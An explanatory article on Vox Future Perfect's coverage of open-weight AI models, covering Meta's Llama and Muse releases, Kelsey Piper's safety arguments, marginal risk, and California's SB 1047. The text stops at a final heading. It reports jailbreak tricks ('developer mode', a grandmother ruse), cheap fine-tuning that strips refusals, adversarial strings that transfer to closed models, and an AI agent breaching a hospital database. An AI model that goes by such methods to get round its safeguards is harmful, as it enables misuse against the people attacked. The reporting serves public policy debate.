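# Vox Future Perfect on open-weight AI models and the open-source debate

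## What did Future Perfect publish about open AI models, and what does releasing a model's weights mean?

Future Perfect is a section of Vox, an American news site, that covers large problems such as poverty, pandemics, factory farming and artificial intelligence. Its outlook comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. From 2023 its writers, chiefly Kelsey Piper, wrote about whether a company that has built a powerful AI model should let anyone download it, a question on which AI companies had begun to disagree. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had just done so with Llama 2. Piper thought the practice would grow more dangerous as models improved. Its defenders, some of whom Vox interviewed, thought it was more dangerous to leave the technology to a handful of firms. As Hedlin (2026) points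 out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, most of the capable models that anyone can download now come from China.

### The section and its main writer on AI

Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who had written about effective altruism and about giving a kidney to a stranger, started Future Perfect with Piper and Abby Higgins as fellow writers, according to Nieman Lab (2018), a Harvard site that covers journalism. Nieman Lab reported that the Rockefeller Foundation funded the launch with a grant of $380,000 over 14 months. The section opened on 15 October 2018, according to the EA Forum's *Future Perfect* entry. It had personal ties to effective altruism from the start. In *Future Perfect*, a talk about the section's first year, Piper recalled first hearing of the project at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, where Matthews was telling people about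 the Rockefeller money.

Piper became the section's most regular writer on AI, and she also wrote its newsletter. Vox's mid-2024 profile, *Kelsey Piper*, gives her title as senior writer and calls the section "effective-altruism-inspired". Her byline on *Inside OpenAI's multibillion-dollar gambit to become a for-profit company* later listed her as a contributing editor. In August 2025 she joined The Argument, a new magazine of liberal opinion edited by Jerusalem Demsas. Tani (2025) broke the news in *The left gets a new publication* on 17 August, the day before the magazine's launch. The Argument's *The Team* page lists her as a staff writer on AI, technology, science and politics. Her Vox columns on open models therefore all predate August 2025.

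### What a company hands over when it releases weights

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each fragment of text that might come next. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and they are close to random when training starts. The developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text, compares each prediction with the fragment that actually followed, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of fragments, the weights contain what the model has learned. The code that runs them is short by comparison and much of it is standard, so anyone with the weights file effectively has the model.

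Muse Glimmer, a model that Meta released in August 2026, has 30 billion weights, according to Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026). At two bytes each, they fill a file of about 60 gigabytes. Meta also publishes compressed versions, which round each weight more coarsely. At a little over half a byte per weight, the file is less than 20 gigabytes, and a good home computer can hold and run it. The largest models need specialised hardware, which a company or university can rent.

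An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through a website, an app or a paid programming interface. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising an MIT Technology Review article, gives the example of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or weapons work and can shut an account. A developer has no such control over a copy on someone else's machine. The owner of the copy can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. Businesses like open models partly for this reason, and it is also a large part of Piper's case against releasing the strongest ones.

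"Open source", the phrase in most of the headlines, strictly means more than releasing the weights. In ordinary software, source code is the text that programmers write and edit, and publishing it lets others see how the program works and rebuild it. A file of weights is closer to the finished program. Outsiders can test and alter it, but they can't tell from it what the model was trained on or why it behaves as it does. For that they would need the training code and a good account of the data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, expects AI developers to provide such an account, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable "open" releases did. Some developers release more. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, cites a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code of a national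 model.

Llama 2 fell short on the data and on the licence. Ghaffary, of Vox's technology desk, reported at the time in *Why Meta is giving away its extremely powerful AI model* that Meta had withheld the training data, which researchers say they need to measure bias. Any company with more than 700 million monthly users, which meant a few of Meta's largest rivals, also had to ask Meta's permission before using the model, a limit that The Conversation also described. The Open Source Initiative's ten criteria rule out discrimination against persons or groups, and a clause aimed at a few competitors seems unlikely to pass. They also rule out discrimination against fields of endeavour, which seems to conflict with Meta's list of forbidden uses. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, still called Llama 2 open source, as did most journalists, including Vox's. In the titles below, "open source"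 means open weights.

### Meta's releases from LLaMA to Muse

Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023, to researchers only. By 7 March, when The Guardian's *TechScape* (2023) reported the leak, users of the message board 4chan had put the model online. In *Open-Source LLMs*, the security expert Bruce Schneier described how programmers immediately modified the model and shrank it until it ran on a laptop. Meta had published the code itself, but the leak of the model's weights started this work, which shows how code and weights differ in practice.

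Llama 2 followed on 18 July 2023, with Microsoft as a partner. This time Meta let businesses use the model for free. Users had to accept a policy on permitted uses, but Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023) observed that Meta would struggle to enforce it once the model was released. This release prompted Vox's first articles on the subject.

Meta released two more versions of Llama in 2024. Morris wrote in Fast Company that Meta announced Llama 3 in April to power its own AI assistant, which it hoped would become the leading one. Llama 3.1 came in July, and its largest version had 405 billion weights, nearly six times as many as the largest Llama 2. Meta was now giving away a model comparable to the best closed ones, so a question that Piper had raised mostly about future systems became more immediate.

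Meta then wavered on the policy. It released Llama 4 in April 2025 to what Claw Times called a disappointing reception. That August, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) noted that Meta had held back Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. Meta reorganised its AI work under Alexandr Wang, and the new group's first product, Muse Spark, was closed. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reads this as an attempt to chase OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models.

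On 10 August 2026 Meta returned, at least partly, to releasing open models. It released Muse Glimmer, a small model trained to imitate Muse Spark, and promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Zuckerberg published a long essay defending openness the same day, and ABC News led with it in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Muse Glimmer uses Apache 2.0, a standard licence that places no limit on large companies. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison called this a step up from the "janky" licences of the Llama years. The new licence does not resolve the issue of the data.

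Meta now seems to run both businesses. A cost comparison on Willison's blog includes another of its models, Muse Ember, alongside paid models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that Meta charges for it by use.

### The articles in order

Vox's first long piece on Llama 2 came from outside Future Perfect. Shirin Ghaffary, a correspondent on the technology desk, published an explainer on 28 July 2023 that presented the cases for and against open release. Piper's column came out a few days later and took a side. Its title described Meta's decision as "more dangerous than you think". A reader who shared the column in the forum post *Examining the Implications of Meta's Decision to Open Source Llama 2* also copied its subtitle, a conditional warning that opening AI up could be a major mistake if AI really is risky.

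Piper returned to the subject in the Future Perfect newsletter at the beginning of February 2024, just after sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift had spread online, and Vox ran a version on its site the same month. She interviewed AI researchers about whether anyone can prevent the misuse of a model after its release. By the middle of that year she had also written two columns on a California bill to regulate the developers of very large models, one of them an interview with its sponsor, the legislator Scott Wiener. The bill would have covered the largest open models, though they were not its main subject, and their developers were among its loudest critics.

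Her last known columns on an open-weight developer were about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model caused a stir in January 2025. The first explains the technical achievement. The second, Vox's *You're wrong about DeepSeek* (2025), opens with the question of why DeepSeek had become famous when Google's Gemini topped a popular ranking and R1 was only fourth.

| Date | Writer | Desk | Piece |
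|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2023 | Ghaffary | Technology | *Why Meta is giving away its extremely powerful AI model* |
| Early August 2023 | Piper | Future Perfect | *Why Meta's move to make its new AI open source is more dangerous ...* |
| February 2024 | Piper | Future Perfect | *Is democratizing AI a bad idea?* (newsletter, with a version on the site) |
| Mid-2024 | Piper | Future Perfect | *The AI bill that has Big Tech panicked* and *Inside the fight over California's new AI bill* |
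| Late January 2025 | Piper | Future Perfect | A first column on DeepSeek |
| 31 January 2025 | Piper | Future Perfect | *You're wrong about DeepSeek* |

Future Perfect published little about open AI models, and Piper wrote nearly all of it. Of Piper's pieces, only those from August 2023 and February 2024 are about open release itself. Piper had left Vox almost a year before July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as good as the best closed ones.

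### Money and independence

A law restricting open-weight models would help the companies that sell closed ones, because customers who cannot download a model have to rent one. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, made a similar point in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), saying that American AI companies would hardly lobby against open-weight models unless they feared them as competitors. Krikorian is not neutral either, since Mozilla campaigns for open AI. Neither is Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to build more open models and whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips that both open and closed models run on. Commercial motives on both sides do not settle who is right, but they give readers a reason to ask who funds the publisher.

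Vox Media, which owns Vox, signed an agreement with OpenAI in May 2024 that lets OpenAI use Vox Media's journalism in ChatGPT, and Vox mentions the agreement in its articles on AI. Piper's two main columns on open models came out before the agreement, so it cannot explain the position she took in them, but it was in force when she wrote about DeepSeek. Future Perfect is also partly funded by donations. According to the EA Forum's list, its larger donors after Rockefeller were James McClave, Animal Charity Evaluators and, from 2021 to 2023, the BEMC Foundation.

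Vox says this funding buys no influence. According to the statement on Piper's profile, Future Perfect makes its editorial decisions separately from fundraising and commercial considerations, and discloses it when writers cover organisations to which they have donated. Vox (2026) says much the same of the whole site in its ethics guidelines, and promises to disclose any current grant or investment relationship with a company it writes about. Read literally, that promise does not cover licensing agreements, which are neither grants nor investments, or a donor's private shareholdings, which are not a relationship between Vox and the company. These cases fall under a looser promise to disclose conflicts of interest "when editorially appropriate". Rockefeller's early funding seems to have come with very little editorial direction, according to 80,000 Hours' *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists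 have room to write about important things*, though 80,000 Hours is itself an effective altruist organisation and so a sympathetic source.

A shared outlook probably shaped the coverage more than any payment did. Many effective altruists were worried about catastrophic risks from AI well before Llama existed, and the section's writers were comfortable in that movement. Several of them have since moved closer to the movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Matthews went to work there (Roush, 2025, *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing*), as did Bryan Walsh, who had covered AI for the section (Roush, 2026, *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving*). Tani reported that Open Philanthropy also invested in The Argument. All these moves came after the articles on open models, so they aren't evidence that anyone paid for a conclusion,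 but they do suggest that the writers approached open release with particular worries already in mind.

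## Why did Kelsey Piper think releasing Llama 2 was dangerous?

Piper's warning in the August 2023 column applied only if AI is risky, so someone who thinks AI poses little risk could agree with it and still welcome Llama 2. According to a ChatGPT summary that a reader included when sharing the column in *Examining the Implications of Meta's Decision to Open Source Llama 2*, Piper granted that open release spreads the technology and speeds up improvements, but doubted that Meta's safety work would survive it. Meta had red-teamed the model, meaning testers tried to provoke harmful answers so that the developers could train the model not to give them. Users who fine-tune Llama 2 may end up with a model that behaves quite differently from the one Meta tested.

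Meta thought the release would make AI safer, because outside developers would tinker with the model. Fortune (2023) contrasted this view with that of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who had predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise". Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told Axios that nobody could predict every use of a model, but that Llama 2 was not one of the "frontier models" that people worried about. Both men could be right, because Clegg was talking about Llama 2 and Sutskever about later models.

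Piper explained the mechanism more fully in the February 2024 newsletter. Zuckerberg had said a few weeks earlier that Meta would keep releasing powerful AI openly. Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (2024) describes the response as polarised.

### How releasing the weights defeats the safeguards

Kelsey Piper wrote that a company can do two things to stop people from misusing its model. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, and it can add a filter that separately checks what users type and what the model produces. DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, had a filter that rejected any request naming a specific person.

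Neither safeguard is reliable. People get around them by telling a chatbot that it is in "developer mode", or that a blind grandmother needs help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Developers close these loopholes when they find them, but users look for new ones.

Piper used the Taylor Swift deepfakes as an example. When someone asks a closed image generator for such a picture, a filter on the company's servers can reject the request because it contains Swift's name or sexual language. If the user finds a wording that gets through, the model may still refuse, and another filter can check the finished picture before the user receives it. If all of these safeguards fail, the company can block the new wording for every user the next day and close the account.

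With an open image generator, a user can download the weights and run them at home without the filter, which is a separate program. Jeffrey Ladish, whose nonprofit Palisade Research studies the risks of AI systems, told Piper that once the weights are out "there's no possibility of filtering". Refusal training is harder to avoid because it is part of the weights, but it is easy to undo. Palisade Research found that about $200 of further training made even the largest Llama 2 model comply with harmful requests without making it less helpful. Many users don't need to do this themselves, because other people post "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share their work.

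The developer can't take back a released model, because it can delete the original file but not the copies. *Llama We Doing This Again?*, a LessWrong forum post, complained that early testers had quickly found problems in Llama 2, a model that "cannot be unreleased or fully patched". Meta could publish a corrected version, but the people it most wanted to stop would have no reason to switch.

The remaining safeguard is the licence. After Reuters reported that the Chinese military had used Llama models to develop AI tools, a Meta policy director said any such use was unauthorised. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* called this reply meaningless because Meta had given up its means of enforcement when it released the weights. A licence may well deter a company with lawyers and a reputation, but it won't do much to stop a foreign army or an anonymous person making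 fake pornography.

Piper argued that people can use an open model for things its developer forbids. This part of the argument is hard to dispute, and Piper reported that the experts agreed on it. The Swift case is weaker evidence than it looks because Piper did not identify the generator behind the images. If it was a closed model with a poor filter, then closed models can fail too, and their advantage is that the owner can fix the filter afterwards.

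The argument also doesn't establish how much harm would result. It shows that a determined user can use all of an open model's capabilities, but that may not matter if the model can't do much.

### What an open model adds to a search engine

Defenders of open release usually reply by asking about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. In a 2024 letter quoted in Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, Zuckerberg argued that because models learn from information already on the internet, the starting point should be whether a model helps people do more harm than they could with a quick Google search. For example, a poison recipe that anyone can find in a minute is not much more dangerous when a chatbot repeats it.

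This is a fair standard, and it means that a common kind of evidence, getting an open model to give a dangerous answer, proves little by itself. A proper test would give the same task to two groups, one with the internet and one with the internet plus a model with its refusals removed, and count against the model only how much further the second group got.

The difference was probably small for the Llama models of 2023 and 2024 where weapons were concerned. Even critics of Meta thought so. *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog about the release of Llama 3.1, criticizes Meta's safety tests as unlikely to have caught a problem, but assumes there was none because the model's capabilities were "not that dangerous at this time".

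The search-engine comparison works less well for Piper's own example, because no search engine will produce a new explicit picture of a person the user chooses. Making one used to take skill and hours with photo-editing software. An uncensored image generator therefore adds a great deal, particularly for people who want to humiliate a classmate or a former partner and lack that skill. Marginal risk depended on the harm in question and was not close to zero for all of them.

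Zuckerberg also argued that open models should be safer because many people can inspect them, as has happened with open-source software. The analogy holds for some flaws, such as leaks of private data, which businesses using the model will want fixed. But while people gladly update a web browser to fix a bug because they are its likely victims, someone using a model to commit fraud will keep the old version that helps them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) accepts that openness has brought considerable benefits in ordinary software, but concludes that rapidly growing capabilities make open AI models riskier, with more scope for misuse and accidents.

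### Why the reply weakens as models improve

Ajeya Cotra, who then worked on AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, told Piper in early 2024 that existing AI systems were "firmly on the side of the internet" rather than weapons. People do harm with sites like Facebook, but restricting those sites as tightly as weapons would make little sense. Cotra thought AI's capabilities might soon be "much more like nuclear weapons", which no society lets civilians own.

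Zuckerberg's test gives different results at the two ends of this range. A search engine finds documents, but someone still has to understand them, work out a plan and carry it out, and most people who want to do something terrible lack the skill or patience. A chatbot that summarises the documents saves a little of that effort, while a model that can plan the task, do the technical parts and correct its own mistakes saves most of it, even if every fact it uses was already online. In 2024, Platformer found Zuckerberg's arguments sound enough for models that did little more than repeat their training data, but less clearly so for software that could carry out complex plans.

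Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, which makes the decision harder. A developer has to decide based on what the model can do on the day of release, but other people will keep finding better ways to use it, perhaps by connecting it to new tools or fine-tuning it on new data. A model that passed a reasonable test of marginal risk could fail the same test two years later, when it would already be on thousands of computers.

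The nuclear comparison has its own problems. Nuclear weapons have no everyday use, whereas a model that can attack a computer network can also help defend it, and most of its users will want it for unrelated tasks. Unlike a ban on civilian ownership of warheads, a ban on civilian ownership of such models would deprive the public of substantial benefits.

Cotra did not think keeping a model closed would solve the problem either. Someone could leak or steal the weights, and people could do damage through the paid interface. Cotra told Piper that most systems too dangerous to release openly are probably too dangerous to train under the practices then common in AI companies. This goes further than Piper's case against Meta, because it also raises doubts about the safety of OpenAI and Google.

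### Hackers with cheap models

By late 2026 there was some evidence about where AI stood between Cotra's two poles, at least for hacking. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on computer security, announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

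The attackers relied on what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, software that security teams originally built to test their own defences. It lets a language model run an attack by probing a target's systems, trying one known weakness after another and learning from each failure. The most common framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC said the attacks cost little because they combined these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to a model's programming interface without permission.

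Old models were good enough for many of the attackers. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which was following dozens of groups that hand decisions over to AI. Loui said the safeguards on older open models such as DeepSeek's were easy to overcome. If the model refused, the attacker could start a new session and ask again, without spending the $200 that Palisade did.

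Loui also described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without saying how to look. Within 90 minutes, the model had found and used a flaw that let it send its own commands to the organisation's database. A human expert could have done the same, but the attacker apparently didn't need that expertise.

Defenders of open models can find support in the same report. The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the AI agents' tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, and the frameworks are noisy enough on a network to be easy to detect, at least for now. Some attackers also bought illegal access instead of downloading a model, so some of these attacks would have happened even without open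 models, though the published figures don't show how many.

Open models seem to have added very little information here, which is the measure Zuckerberg uses. But the NCSC also described an "uplift in capability": the frameworks were faster than people working unaided, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. Many organisations had been safe mainly because no one had time to check every forgotten password and unpatched server. That protection is disappearing, partly because of cheap open models. I think these models are far less dangerous than nuclear weapons, but more dangerous than the internet was in 2024.

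On 1 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute, one with no deliberately planted flaw. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best open models about six months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, people will be able to download comparable models by the middle of 2027.

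### Removing the ability before release

Both safeguards that Piper described leave a dangerous ability in the model and try to stop people from using it. A developer of open models can also try to keep the model from acquiring the ability. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data.

Removing hacking skills had a real but modest effect. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain the new model would otherwise have made.

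The most likely explanation is that the skill came mostly from elsewhere. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two models share the same base and differ mainly in the later stages of training, where Moonshot gave the new model far more practice on hundreds of kinds of tasks. Breaking into a program takes much the same understanding as writing or repairing one, so a model that becomes very good at programming will probably become fairly good at hacking, whether or not it reads about hacking. To get the score back down to 33%, Moonshot might have had to sacrifice the coding ability that its customers want.

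The method does have an advantage over refusal training. Someone who trains away a refusal gets the full ability, whereas an ability the model never learned has to be taught. That takes suitable data, some expertise and, for a model of nearly three trillion weights, expensive hardware. These requirements should stop casual users, but a well-funded criminal group or an intelligence agency could probably meet them, and the removal does nothing about the 81% that remains. The method may work better for other dangers. Knowledge of how to make a particular pathogen more infectious, for instance, overlaps less with what most customers need, so a developer could perhaps remove more of it while losing less that customers use.

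A developer that measures the ability before release can also keep the weights private if the score is too high, though Moonshot published its weights after measuring a score of 81%.

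## How did the coverage weigh misuse against concentration of power, and what rules did it favour?

A company that keeps its weights private can turn away a forger or a hacker, but it can also turn away anyone else, raise its prices, or withdraw a model that thousands of businesses depend on. Kelsey Piper acknowledged this in the February 2024 newsletter, writing that open release "democratizes AI, restricts the power of censorial governments" and lets important research go on without companies interfering. For example, a government can order a company to make its chatbot avoid a subject, but it can't easily control a copy on someone's laptop.

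Piper called this the good news and turned to the bad news in the next sentence. A later section of the newsletter is headed "The power and promise of open AI research", but nearly all of it is about how dangerous future systems might become and who should test them. Readers learned in detail how people remove a model's safeguards, but very little about what a handful of companies might do with control of the technology.

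### The technology desk's version

Ghaffary had given the defenders more space in July 2023, including some who wanted the weights for practical reasons. Anton Troynikov, a co-founder of the database company Chroma, pointed out that a business running Meta's Llama 2 on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to anyone else, so doctors could use the model without exposing patients' records. Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face was impressed that outsiders had taken only a week to improve on Llama 2. Stability AI had used it to build FreeWilly, a model that beat the original in some tests.

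The argument about power came from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who said open models could keep a few companies from controlling AI. He also warned of a "monoculture", in which thousands of apps run on GPT-4 and a trick that defeats its safeguards works in all of them. That is a good reason to want many different models, but publishing weights doesn't guarantee variety, because developers may all build on the same free model. Open weights can also help people attack closed models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* describes how researchers used the weights of two open models to compute strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

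Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a Senate hearing that regulators would find it easier to watch the most advanced work if fewer companies were doing it. He also suggested that a model should need a government licence once it passed certain "capability thresholds", and Ghaffary reported that some supporters of openness seemed to agree. Ghaffary and Piper agreed on most of the facts but emphasised different worries. Ghaffary ended by granting the risks but finding "clear benefits for all of us" in having more people think about AI, while Piper's newsletter ended with a warning about worse to come.

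### Zuckerberg's case against closed models

Zuckerberg made the power argument at greater length in a July 2024 letter accompanying Llama 3.1. In a passage quoted by TIME, he wrote that open release would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". He drew on Meta's long quarrel with Apple, which limits what Meta can build for the iPhone and takes a cut of its revenue. He argued that if a few companies owned all the good AI models, they could treat every other business the same way.

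He then argued that closing models wouldn't even keep them from dangerous people, because China is good at espionage and most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop it from stealing weights. If models were closed, the leading ones would belong to a few big companies and America's adversaries, "while startups, universities, and small businesses miss out on opportunities". Governments and large institutions could keep lesser criminals in check, he said, because they would run similar models with much more computing power.

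This argument is stronger than a general plea for freedom, because if the most capable adversary will get the weights anyway, closing a model mainly shuts out less capable people, most of whom are harmless.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, replied that Zuckerberg's solution to theft was "to just give it to them for free". Stealing weights takes skill and can fail, while publishing them also gives them to the many groups that could never have stolen them. Miotti also doubted that defenders could use their extra computing power in time, since a virus can kill within days while a treatment may take years. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, objected that large actors are not all benevolent, and that countries with weak institutions and little money would suffer most from AI-powered attacks. The hacked Argentine healthcare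 organisation is the kind of victim Chaudhry had in mind.

Zuckerberg's answer on crime is also hard to reconcile with his argument about power, because the answer works only if governments and large companies keep far more computing power than everyone else. Open release would spread the models but leave the data centres with their current owners.

### Linux and Meta's motives

The letter took Linux as its model. Linux is a free operating system that volunteers and companies wrote together, and it now runs most of the world's servers. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Elizabeth Seger and her co-authors accept that Linux spread power by giving people competitive alternatives to Windows and macOS, but they doubt that open AI models will do as much. A programmer with an ordinary computer could read the Linux code, change any line and build a new version. Training a leading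 AI model already cost between $10 million and $100 million in computing in 2023, and they expected that to rise to billions. Outsiders could adapt Meta's Llama model, but they had to wait for Meta to train the next version.

Openness can even add to a company's power. Meta can build outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire programmers who already know its models. Ghaffary similarly wrote in the explainer that outside help would save Meta some of the expense of catching up with OpenAI and Google. Doubters quoted in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the field with a free model. In a law review, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) warn that technology giants can use openness "to entrench their own power", even as it lets startups and researchers in. Zuckerberg, in turn, suggested that closed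 companies had commercial reasons for warning governments about free models.

The argument can be right whatever Meta's motives, but those motives affect how long anyone can rely on Meta to keep releasing models. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, cautioned that Meta "may stop releasing models at any time". By July 2025 Zuckerberg was writing about the risks of superintelligence and the need for care over what to release, and Fortune (2025) contrasted this change of tone with the letter from a year before. When Meta resumed open releases in August 2026, Zuckerberg said in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that he was "more worried about centralization than I am about any of the specific risks" that others discuss. People who had downloaded Llama could keep using it throughout, and to that extent Meta had given up power over them, but they had no say in its decisions about what to release.

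### Sharing access without publishing weights

Seger and her co-authors proposed ways to get the benefits of openness with less risk. One is staged release, in which a developer offers successively larger versions of a model through its own servers and watches how people use them. If the developer has to add many safeguards between versions, that is a strong sign that publishing the weights would lead to misuse, because users could remove those safeguards.

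Researchers often need more than a chat window, since they may want to retrain a model or look at its internal workings. A developer could let approved researchers download the weights, after checking who they are and putting a unique fingerprint in each copy to trace leaks. But the weights could still leak, as those of the first LLaMA did. A safer option is a research interface, which gives outsiders deeper access while the weights stay on the company's machines. But then the company decides which questions outsiders can investigate, and it may favour people who won't embarrass it. The paper therefore suggests that an independent body should decide who gets access.

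These arrangements could replace much of what open weights do for safety research. They do less to limit the concentration of power, because a company that grants access can take it away. To address that, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* proposes political measures, including citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, taxes that redistribute AI profits, and a "golden share" that can outvote all other shares and is held by a trust that answers to the public. These measures would influence decisions that releasing weights can't, such as whether a company should train a model at all. But a company has little reason to adopt the stronger ones unless a government requires it to. The paper also concedes that companies might use safety as an excuse to hold back competitors, much as Zuckerberg suspected.

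### Liability, testing and red lines

The people Kelsey Piper interviewed in 2024 were more concerned with preventing harm than with sharing power. She asked her readers whether someone who makes an uncensored image generator is at fault if other people use it to create child pornography.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, wanted legislation to make open-source developers liable, though he thought people needed to debate which harms it should cover and what kind of liability to impose. He wanted the law to weigh a technology's benefits against its harms, and to make a developer stop if the harm was very great. The threat of a lawsuit might make developers careful, but courts act after the harm is done, and it may be hard to prove that a particular model caused it, especially when a criminal has altered the model.

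Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research wanted developers to test a model before releasing it. He admitted that nobody knew what standard a model should have to meet, but said that a company releasing something like Llama 2 knows people will misuse it and should have to do the cost-benefit analysis. Ajeya Cotra proposed a stricter rule that would have every developer, open or closed, test its systems against "red lines you've identified in advance". Setting them beforehand matters because a company that has already spent heavily on a model will be tempted to judge its test results acceptable.

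Cotra thinks most systems that are too dangerous to open are also too dangerous to train, which would mean restricting their development rather than just their release. She told Piper that a private company that built nuclear weapons would be more dangerous if it sold them to everyone, but that "a lot of the danger is building them in the first place". Keeping a model's weights private lowers the chance that they reach the wrong people, but even a small chance may be too high for a system that could kill millions.

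Zuckerberg and Cotra started from nearly the same premise, that companies can't protect their models' weights. Zuckerberg concluded that companies might as well publish them, while Cotra concluded that companies shouldn't create the most dangerous models yet. If Cotra is right, the argument over open and closed models matters mainly for those that are too harmful to give away but whose leak wouldn't be a catastrophe, such as an image generator that can make convincing fake pornography. Better security would enlarge this group, because companies could then safely keep more dangerous models. For models too dangerous to keep safely, a rule that applied only to open developers would leave much of the danger unaddressed.

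People's estimates of how large the dangerous group will be depend on what they expect AI to become. Dean Ball, in his AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, traces much of the dispute to whether people foresee a single, almost godlike superintelligence. Those who expect many competing systems have less reason to fear any one release. Those who expect a single superintelligence have reason to worry about closed models too, because the company that owned it would have extraordinary power.

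### California's attempt at a rule

In 2024 California nearly made some of these ideas law. Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to test them for catastrophic risks, reduce any they found and be able to shut the models down. The bill was aimed at the more powerful systems that Piper and Cotra expected, not at deepfakes. It would not have applied to Llama 2, since Seger and her co-authors estimated that the largest version cost no more than $3.4 million to train.

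Open-source developers worried about how Meta would respond to California's SB 1047. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that Meta might stop releasing open models for fear of lawsuits, and that many startups build on these models because they can't afford to train their own. The head of Hugging Face called the bill a "huge blow", according to Columbia Journalism Review, and the entrepreneur Jeremy Howard thought it would consolidate power. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* predicted that the bill would make open models at the future frontier "challenging, if not impossible".

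Piper (2024) raised this worry with Wiener in July, saying that nobody wants a genuinely dangerous model released but that developers feared the bill would make companies "way too conservative". Wiener replied that he had already amended it twice for them. Under the amendments, developers would not have to shut down copies they no longer possessed, and would stop being liable for a model if someone else changed it substantially. He added that only the attorney general could sue under the bill, whereas existing law let anyone harmed by a careless developer sue.

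In the version of the bill that reached the governor, the second concession passed responsibility to the person who altered a model only if they spent at least $10 million on fine-tuning, as readers pointed out in the comments on Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047*. Palisade had removed Llama 2's refusals for $200, so Meta would have remained responsible for the cheap alteration that worried Piper most. One commenter, Nick Moran, argued that no developer could test every possible modification, so the bill effectively banned releasing the weights of the models it covered.

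Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just spent two years at OpenAI, defended the clause. He imagined a company that knows its model could help anyone start a pandemic, trains it to refuse such requests, and publishes the weights. Someone else undoes that training, and a third person uses the model to kill ten million people. Aaronson thought the company would have been reckless, and that a law that stopped it from publishing would be working as intended. His example is persuasive, but the company in it already knows what its model can do. Moran's objection applies to a company that has tested its model honestly and still can't tell what others will do with it. Such a company might decide never to publish, even if the model would have been harmless.

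The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but the governor vetoed it. Vox later explained its successor, SB 53, which Wiener introduced in 2025. SB 53 calls for developers of frontier models to publish plans for reducing catastrophic risks.

### Where Piper and her colleagues stood

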